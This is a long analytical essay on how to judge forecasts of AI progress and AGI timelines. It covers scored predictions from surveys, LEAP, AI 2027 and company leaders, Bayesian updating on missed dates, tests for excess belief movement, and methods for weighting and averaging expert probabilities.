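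The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust, so it sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so neither side of the debate over these risks can cite the tournament as proof that better forecasters agree with it. The result isn't strong evidence that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated, because so few of the questions were about AI that someone who was right about language models but wrong about hydrogen would have been scored as average.

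Agreement among the superforecasters was not a sign of accuracy either. Hadshar reports that the spread of their dates for an "advanced AI" system narrowed by 38% during the tournament, around a median of 2060. The nine AI experts who answered the same question had a median of 2046, and the spread of their dates widened by 35%. Nobody can score those dates yet, but the same superforecasters gave the AI results in the table an average chance of less than 10%.

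### People who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website with a monthly newsletter, asked its readers to predict the coming year in AI. The 421 respondents came mainly through the newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the answers together, so some of this community's best-known members helped assess its forecasts.

Most respondents were early in their careers. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years before the median in a survey of researchers that AI Impacts ran at about the same time. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A few were experienced forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

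OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting scores below include it.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
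| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, expected too little progress on two and expected too much on one. The OSWorld forecast first looked like a near miss, but Epoch AI later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. How accurate the FrontierMath forecast looks depends partly on when people answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that people who answered before o3 was announced gave a median forecast below the 24% that o3 then scored, so AI had beaten their forecast for the end of 2025 before the year began. People who answered later knew o3's score and gave much higher forecasts.

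The respondents' forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The out-of-date starting figure supplied by the survey explains only part of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would move from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

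This is a good one-year record on benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the respondents' AGI dates are better than other people's. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. No panel of academics or superforecasters answered the same questions, and one might have done just as well.

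### Forecasts that events overtook

LEAP puts the same questions to different groups. Its second survey had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Most of LEAP's deadlines are still ahead, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

The widest comparison so far comes from a member of the panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself against what happened over the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to compare. He is also scoring his own side of the debate, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that there was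 a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

| Question | Panel median | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | 33% or 53% by about the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks done with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Not given | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
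| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (frontier companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Some of his figures differ from LEAP's. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives 33%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after the survey closed on 20 December. The test's problems change over time, so the two scores may come from different sets. Both are far above the experts' forecast of 14%, and the lower one equals their median forecast for the end of 2030.

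The experts underestimated AI progress, but only by a handful of problems on one small test. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. On that count, the experts expected AI to solve two of them by the end of 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

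Todd also writes that most people expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the result to 8 May, when METR posted a time of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd may have used the date of the model instead of the date of the measurement. The result beat the public's median forecast but was slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters, with seven months of the forecast period left. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so these two groups underestimated the pace of progress much less than they did for LiveCodeBench Pro.

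Todd reports that of five forecasts he made for LEAP, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. He forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it had reached 94% about thirteen months after he joined the panel. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had expected something like this in about 2054. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the solution, which could take years, so both forecasts are provisional misses.

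### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027* contains many numerical predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, compared 15 of them with what happened and estimated that progress overall had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project averaged first within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then across the categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%.

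Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly as the scenario had described. To see the effect, suppose those seven ran at 95% of the predicted pace, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, ran at 57.5%:

- Counting every prediction equally gives (7 × 95 + 8 × 57.5) / 15 = 75%.
- Counting every category equally gives (95 + 4 × 57.5) / 5 = 65%.

The project prefers the second method because it cares more about what AI can do than about how much computing power it uses. That is reasonable, but a 65% from one method is not comparable with a 75% from the other. The project put the pace at about 75% in July 2026, and Todd cites one of its updates for a range of 70% to 90%. Before concluding that AI progress had sped up, a reader would need to check that the project had averaged the same way each time.

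The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the scenario's 85%. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the scenario's own model, but at 66% of the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error. According to Todd, the largest AI company had an annualised revenue of about $65 billion in September 2026, compared with the scenario's $38 billion.

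The authors also graded their descriptions of AI in 2025 and found most of them on pace. Some were easy to get right, and they admit that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. But they marked themselves down for predicting that one company would lead its rivals by three to nine months, because the real gap was two months at most.

The scenario's dates were modes, and its authors' medians were later, so a pace below 100% does not by itself mean the forecast failed. The comparison is more useful for showing which parts of the scenario happened later than predicted.

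### Company leaders and other bold predictions

The leaders of AI companies have not answered a long, shared set of questions, so their record consists of remarks. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that something they say will happen in six months will take six to eighteen. He describes them as only a little too optimistic. An error of up to a factor of three is serious for anyone planning around the date, though it is smaller than Todd's own error on FrontierMath, where he expected progress to take about five times as long as it did.

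Forecasters did worse in two lists of public predictions. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest of her yearly reviews, judged twelve predictions about 2025. Nine were for faster progress than occurred, and one, her own, was for slower progress. Another was partly right, and the sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent predictions, had graded five by September 2026 and counted one as correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

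Both lists include predictions by two company leaders among the misses. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the number of lines is what matters, so a different reading could change the grade. The AI Forecast Ledger adds a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

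Hit-or-miss grading doesn't show how far off a prediction was. One person on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That prediction missed, but if the September 2026 solution holds up, it was less than a year too early, while the median researcher's forecast was about 28 years too late.

### Why panels look slow and pundits look fast

Suppose a panel's forecasts for a milestone range from six months to six years, with a median of 30 months, and the milestone arrives after 18 months. The median forecast was a year too late. But if only the two members with the earliest forecasts, six and nine months, post about it and get quoted, someone who collects public predictions will find that forecasters expected the milestone too early. Taylor acknowledges this selection effect in her own sample.

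The date of the check also affects which errors it finds. A review of predictions about 2025 misses forecasts that were too slow, because it leaves out everyone who expected an event in 2035 that happened in 2025. Checking before the deadline misses forecasts that were too fast. Record scores on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December 2026 that was too slow may fail in March, while one that was too fast can't fail until the deadline. Todd published in October, too early to identify some of the overestimates. He says his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be one of them.

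The groups were also predicting different things. Panels most often underestimated progress on benchmarks, while many of the failed public predictions were about AI replacing workers or outperforming people at everything. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. But revenue, an economic measure, also grew faster than both the AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's superforecasters expected. Customers can evidently spend a lot on AI before it changes employment figures.

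Many of the misses have the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, which made several of his forecasts too slow. With a correlation of 0.6 between them, four such questions provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Expert forecasts are not always too slow, though. Those in the 2016 survey were about right over more than six years.

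### Which groups have earned weight

People who follow AI closely have earned the most weight for forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead. The AI Digest's respondents did well in 2025, and AI experts beat superforecasters on the four questions from 2022. The case for giving superforecasters less weight has since weakened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The public's median was 2037. Any of these forecasts should also be compared with a simple extrapolation of the trend, which individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat.

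Superforecasters are still credible on rare events and slow-moving quantities, where assuming little change usually works. On jobs and growth, the cautious majority has been right so far, as have sceptics who doubted that AI would replace large numbers of workers by 2025. Their forecasts of how fast AI will spread through the economy therefore deserve weight, but this record doesn't justify the same trust in their forecasts of what AI can do. Marcus, one of the sceptics, also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics that Todd now counts among the few good ones.

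No group has a strong record on revenue. *AI 2027* came close for 2025 but was far too low for September 2026, and the panels' forecasts were too low both times. Company leaders may know which capabilities are coming next, but the dates they predict have usually been too early, and nobody has scored a complete list of their predictions. Until someone does, a leader's claim about what the next models will do deserves more weight than the predicted date.

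## Judging a forecast date before the event has happened

Most scored AI forecasts looked only a year or two ahead. To apply those scores to a date in 2035 or 2050, a reader has to assume that accuracy over one year carries over to ten or twenty-five, and there is only limited evidence for this. A reader can also test a distant date directly before AGI arrives, by scoring the probability the forecaster gave to AGI arriving in the years that have already passed, and by looking at how the forecaster has revised the date.

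### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

A good record on near-term forecasts may count in favor of someone's AGI date, because near and distant events share causes. If AI keeps improving faster than most people expect, benchmark results will come early and AGI probably will too. So someone who judged the pace correctly in 2025 was right about one of the things that will determine when AGI arrives.

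A forecast date also depends on how much capability the forecaster thinks AGI requires. Suppose Mina thinks it requires ten more doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete, and expects a doubling every four months. Her date is 40 months away. Jonas thinks it requires 20 doublings at eight months each, so his is 160 months away. Over the next year the task length doubles three times, as Mina predicted. Jonas should adopt her pace, which cuts his total from 160 months to 80. But neither of them has learned whether AGI requires ten doublings or 20, and Mina's accuracy about the pace is no reason to prefer her answer. The biological anchors model has the same limitation, since new data can correct its growth rates but not its assumptions about how much computation AGI needs.

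Sarma and colleagues argue that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether AI will score above 90% on a named test next year but badly calibrated on when it will match people in general. Nobody has data showing whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI.

### Evidence from forecasts of 10 and 25 years

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned another. He found it hard to learn much from any of them. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple benchmark to compare them with. Forecasting tournaments don't provide the missing evidence. In the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first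 superforecasters, most forecasts were made one to six months ahead, and a forecast of AGI in 2047 covers more than forty times even the six-month period.

The best direct test began in 1988 and 1997, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and generalists for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadlines had passed in 2022. Thirteen people in the first round and 34 in the second estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power. Specialists were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for the others. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of such declarations, which nobody could have known at the time. Specialists had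 no advantage on changes to national borders, which only the second round covered (0.097, compared with 0.092).

As forecasts reached further ahead, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Accuracy therefore lasted longer on the subject where specialists had an advantage, which is some support for judging distant forecasts by near ones. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they studied, because it made their work look important. Both specialists and non-specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less. This is mildly reassuring for readers who suspect AI experts of exaggerating for the same reason.

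The study is weak evidence, though. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had also acquired the bomb by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the specialists ranked the candidates almost perfectly even at 25 years, and suggests that the questions may have been easy. A specialist could score well by knowing that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to test a bomb, but AGI is a single event with nothing to rank it against. The study also isn't independent of Muehlhauser's review. Open Philanthropy published the review and helped fund the study, and the study's acknowledgements thank Muehlhauser for prodding the team to write it.

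A forecaster's good record on short-term AI predictions deserves some weight when they forecast a distant date, mainly for the part of the forecast that depends on how fast AI progresses.

Tetlock and colleagues also find that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up, a mistake that a reader can catch before the outcome is known. An event with a 1% chance every year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance within five years and 12% within 25. If the yearly chance stayed the same, 10% in five years would mean 41% in 25. Her figures imply that the yearly chance falls from about 2% to about 0.1% after the fifth year. She may have a reason, such as expecting investment to collapse, but more likely she never thought about the longer period.

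### Scoring the time that has passed

A forecaster who thought AGI might well have arrived by now should lose some credibility if it hasn't. Suppose that at the start of 2026 Aisha gave a 30% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of the year, Bram gave 2%, and a reader trusted them equally. Aisha therefore gave a 70% chance that it wouldn't arrive, and Bram gave 98%. If it doesn't arrive, the reader should multiply the odds favoring Aisha over Bram by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, which moves them from even to about 42 to 58.

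That is a small change given how much the two disagree. If the event had happened, the odds would have moved to 15 to 1 in Aisha's favour. Evidence against someone who forecasts an early date builds up slowly, as the next table shows for the rest of the two forecasts.

| No AGI by the end of | Aisha's original chance of arrival | Bram's original chance of arrival | Reader's trust in Aisha |
|---|---|---|---|
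| 2026 | 30% | 2% | 42% |
| 2028 | 55% | 5% | 32% |
| 2030 | 75% | 10% | 22% |
| 2035 | 90% | 25% | 12% |

Scoring forecasters before the event has happened requires the forecasts they originally published. If a forecaster moves her date to a later year every January and the reader looks only at the latest version, the years that pass without the event never count against her.

A year without AGI changes the reader's own forecast more than it changes their trust in the two forecasts. At the start of 2026, an equal mixture of the two gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A year later, the chance is 17%. It would be 19% if the reader still trusted both forecasts equally, so most of the drop is because AGI has one year less to arrive.

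One such test is coming soon. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%, using a more precise definition of its own. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, a reader who had given the two forecasts equal weight should give Anthropic's 24% and Redwood Research's 76%, assuming Anthropic's prediction meant a 70% chance. If it meant only 51%, the split is 34 to 66. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also predicted intermediate steps.

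Those steps can outweigh a year without AGI. Suppose Aisha and Bram also said how likely an AI system was to complete month-long software projects by the end of 2026, assuming no AGI by then. Aisha gave 60% and Bram 10%. If a system does it, the odds on Aisha rise sixfold. Multiplying by the factor of 0.71 for AGI not arriving gives odds of 4.3 to 1, or 81% trust in Aisha, even though the main event she forecast didn't happen. If no system does it, trust in her falls to 24%. However, the 81% mostly reflects her judgement of the pace of progress, and like Mina she could still be wrong about how much more progress AGI requires.

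The AI Futures Project uses milestones to revise the dates in its own scenario. It estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation corrects the pace but keeps the scenario's assumption about how capable AI must be before it can take over its own development.

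In a typical run of the project's 2025 model at the scenario's speed, AI can complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. METR's record in May was about three hours, so reaching three weeks would take more than five doublings in under eight months. If anyone can still measure tasks that long, a clear miss would count against the scenario's speed. The project guessed that by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would happen in 2027.

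### If people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

The elapsed-time test assumes that everyone can tell whether the event has happened. In 2026 that assumption is no longer safe, since more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey answered that AGI, loosely defined, already existed. If they are right, and Aisha and Bram both had that definition in mind, the odds on Aisha are now 15 to 1 (94%). If both meant AI that can do every job as well as a professional, the odds will be 0.71 to 1 (42%) unless such a system appears by the end of the year. How much to trust Aisha therefore depends on the definition, and it is possible that neither forecaster wrote one down.

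Aisha and Bram may also have meant different things by "AGI". If she forecast the loose version and he forecast the strict one, her event could have happened while his hadn't, and that wouldn't show that either forecast was better. The share of researchers who answered yes also doesn't measure the chance that AGI has arrived, since they may all agree on what today's systems can do and disagree only about whether to call them AGI.

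AGI forecasts are hard to judge partly because AI's abilities are so uneven. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A definition that requires expert-level performance on every task stays coherent however uneven the abilities are, but it makes progress towards AGI hard to judge. Older forecasts also had vague targets. Muehlhauser's collection includes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count.

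Forecasting platforms have to choose a definition for each question, and the answers vary accordingly. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects median forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, listed these in June 2026:

- AGI performs any computer-based task in one hour, by the end of 2026: 30%.
- AGI arrives before 2028: 27%.
- AI surpasses humans in coding ability, by December 2026: 17%.

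These forecasts make little sense as statements about one event, since the first has a deadline a year earlier than the second but a higher probability. Different groups of people may have answered the two questions, but the questions also have different rules for deciding the answer.

### What revisions can reveal

The way forecasters change their minds is also evidence of how well they forecast. If Greta expects next month's news to raise her probability of AGI by 2035, she should raise it today. Her next change should therefore be zero on average, given what she knows now.

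Rises and falls don't have to be equally common. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within twelve months, with the same risk each month. If nothing happens in the first month, she should drop to about 28%. She can predict that small fall with 97% confidence, and it is balanced by the 3% chance that the event happens and her forecast jumps to 100%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this principle into a test. They measure two things:

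- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 50%, like the measure used to score cruxes.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In one of their examples, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the reduction in her uncertainty.

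Now suppose Greta's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 50%, 30% and 60% over four years.

| Change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | **0.22** | **−0.08** | **0.30** |

She has changed her mind three times and is less certain than when she started. All of the excess comes from the two rises that began below 50%, and none from the reversal between them, because the test mainly detects people who keep drifting back towards 50%.

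A rational forecaster could still follow this path. Someone who starts at 20% and updates correctly will reach 50% at most 40% of the time, because if she reached it more often, her 20% would have been too low. By the same reasoning, she will then fall to 30% at most 71% of the time, and rise from there to 60% at most half the time. The whole path therefore has a probability of at most one in seven, so following it is far from proof of irrationality. By the simplest of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, rejecting rationality at the usual 95% level for one forecaster who starts at 20% requires total movement of 3.2, and Greta's is 0.22. A single path with very little movement proves even less, since the forecaster may just not have received any important news.

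The test works better on many forecasts at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Since data on AGI is scarce, a reader could measure how much a forecaster moves on dozens of short-term questions, and could then be wary of her latest AGI revision if she usually moves too much.

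*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster who does this will move her date for every minor model release, but not far enough when AI does something she had thought was ten years off.

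### The medians of Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus

Most forecasters publish a median year instead of a probability for a fixed date, and the test doesn't work on median years. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however much it swings, could come from a rational person. A forecast that moves between 2030 and 2060 is alarming if the forecaster claims to know the date within five years, but unremarkable if their distribution covers three centuries. Medians have the same problem, so a reader also needs to know the spread.

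The medians in the table can therefore show whether a forecast moved earlier or later, but not whether anyone changed their forecast too much. Cotra's medians come from Astral Codex Ten, and the crowd's come from Sarma and colleagues and the AI Digest. Kokotajlo's first median comes from Lifland's interview with AXRP, and his last two come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

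| Forecaster | When | Median | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Early 2050s | Transformative AI |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | Transformative AI |
| Kokotajlo | On starting *AI 2027* | About 2027 | Intelligence explosion |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion |
| Kokotajlo | Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Automated coder |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Automated coder |
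| Lifland | December 2024 | 2032 | AGI |
| Lifland | April 2025 | 2031 | AGI |
| Lifland | July 2025 | 2033 | AGI |
| Metaculus | Some years before 2025 | About 50 years away | AGI, several definitions |
| Metaculus | 2025 | About five years away | AGI, several definitions |
| Metaculus and Manifold | June 2026 | About the start of 2030 | AGI |

Before interpreting a change in a forecast date, the reader has to check that both dates refer to the same milestone. Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to late 2029 reflects both a change of mind and a change of milestone. His move from late 2029 to mid-2028 is easier to interpret because both dates are for an automated coder, which the AI Futures Project says exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. However, no company is likely to face that choice. Some newspapers made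 a worse mistake by comparing the scenario's modal year with later medians, although the project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Forecasters may revise a date for reasons other than news about AI, even when the event they are forecasting stays the same. Lifland moved from 2032 to 2031 after two versions of the team's model gave earlier dates for superhuman coding than his own, then to 2033 after corrections to the model. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists a switch to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements as the first reason for the project's shorter forecasts of April 2026. Another forecaster, commenting under the update, first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland. He said his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Revisions like these mainly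 show readers how rough the dates are.

Cotra's and Metaculus's forecasts moved a long way in one direction. This is consistent with underreaction to strong evidence. If a forecaster's date has come forward by five years after each of four new models, a reader should probably expect a fifth move and adjust for it in advance. But the moves may also reflect one large surprise, the success of language models, which forecasters learned about gradually. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved both ways, and the April update opens with a reminder that the project had promised to do so. That is mildly encouraging, because revisions that always go one way are easier to predict, and predictable revisions suggest underreaction. However, people who overreact to weak evidence also reverse themselves often, so moving both ways doesn't prove good judgement.

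A forecaster can rationally push her date for AGI back by a year every year, though this looks suspicious. If she thinks AGI has a constant 13% chance of arriving each year, her median will always be about five years away. The years without AGI should still count against her. Her forecasts gave only a 25% chance of ten such years in a row, so after ten of them a reader should prefer a rival who had thought them likely.

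Uncertainty should also shrink over time, at least on average. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a reply on the project's blog said that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". But if progress turned out slower than expected, the forecasts could become wider, because the probability would spread over many later years. So a wider range after a year of slow progress is not a sign that the forecasters are being evasive.

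A forecaster could make this testable by publishing one extra number each quarter, such as the probability of an automated coder by the end of 2028. After five years and a few dozen such questions, a reader would have enough changes in the probabilities to test.

### When a group revises together

Lifland's forecast moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's in the April update. The two share a model and a data source, and both adopted the new METR measurements, so their two revisions are little more evidence than one would be. The same applies when a community shortens its timelines in the week after a model release.

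Suppose five colleagues each raise their probability of AGI by 2032 from 30% to 40% because of the same impressive model. Each revision multiplies the odds by about 1.56. A listener who also starts at 30% and treats the five revisions as independent evidence will multiply her odds by about 9 and end up at 80%. If she hadn't heard of the model and trusts their reading of it, she should move only to 40%. If she had already seen the model and moved to 40%, their revisions should move her further only if they know something about it that she doesn't.

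Five revisions in the opposite direction after a disappointing release also count as one. The five paths likewise count as one in the movement test, so finding the same excess movement in all of them would not be five times as much evidence against the forecasts.

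## Setting the weights, with a worked case

After these checks, a reader has several probabilities for the same event and an opinion about how far to trust each. To combine them, she needs weights and an averaging rule, and the weights usually matter more. One forecaster tested several methods on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. Giving recent forecasts more weight cut the average Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, while changing the averaging rule cut it only to 0.130.

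### Why not average the years

Averaging forecasters' median dates can produce a year that none of them considers likely. If one forecaster says 2031 and another says 2101, the average is 2066. Averaging also fails when a forecaster puts 60% on "never", because that forecast has no median date.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a food safety example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The experts' medians averaged 533, and the true number was 200. Combining the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median gave an answer close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights.

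Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, suggests that this is because a few experts' guesses are so far off that the average may never settle, however many experts join. It is therefore better to combine the experts' probabilities of arrival by a fixed date, and to repeat this for other dates if the reader wants a curve.

### Probabilities or log-odds

Suppose one expert gives an event 10% and another gives it 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The main alternative is to average the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 3.2%. The two rules differ most when someone is very confident. If the second expert says 0.1% instead of 1%, the average probability falls only to 5%, but the log-odds average falls to 1%.

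*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the first rule. If one of several experts is right and nobody knows which, averaging their probabilities is the correct calculation. It also limits the damage from a careless source, whereas a single extremely confident forecast can shift a log-odds average by any amount. Log-odds averages also don't always sum to 100%. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: AGI arrives by 2035, between 2036 and 2060, or later or never. Three forecasters each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The log-odds average is about 32.5% for each outcome, which totals about 97%. One commenter proposed rescaling the figures to 100%, but then the answer for 2035 depends on whether anyone asked about the other periods.

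Another commenter simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop reading at different, random times. Those who read longest tend to have the most extreme forecasts and the best information, so the log-odds average did better. It also did slightly better in the Metaculus test.

Averaging log-odds is a reasonable default for a yes-or-no question put to people who have each weighed the evidence. Averaging probabilities suits rival models when only one of them can be right. Some forecasters also push the average further towards 0% or 100%, because people with independent evidence should jointly be more confident than any one of them. Members of one community mostly share their evidence, so this step would make their combined forecast overconfident.

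### Weights from past performance

The best-studied way to weight experts by their record is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model:

1. Each expert answers some test questions from their field, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. The analyst knows the true answers or soon will.
2. The analyst checks whether about 5% of the true answers fall below the expert's lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit this pattern at least as badly by chance.
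3. A second score rewards narrow ranges.
4. The product of the two scores sets the weight. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight.

Suppose Vera and Otto each answer ten questions with equally narrow ranges. All ten true answers fall inside Vera's ranges, five on each side of her medians, so her accuracy score is 0.55. Five true answers fall outside Otto's ranges, three below and two above, so his score is 0.014. If Otto's score meets the cutoff, Vera gets about forty times his weight.

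The method nearly always beats equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that these comparisons test the method on those same questions and score it with its own formula. Early tests on other questions gave mixed results. In one, the method won in 9 of 14 studies, which could be luck. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of each study's questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies. With more data, Cooke and colleagues later found that they won in 42 of 49.

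These are good results, though the method's inventor co-wrote both papers. The gain came from narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, performance weights averaged 0.43 and equal weights averaged 0.54. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Narrower ranges don't help in the same way with a forecast of whether AGI will arrive by 2030, because that forecast is a single probability.

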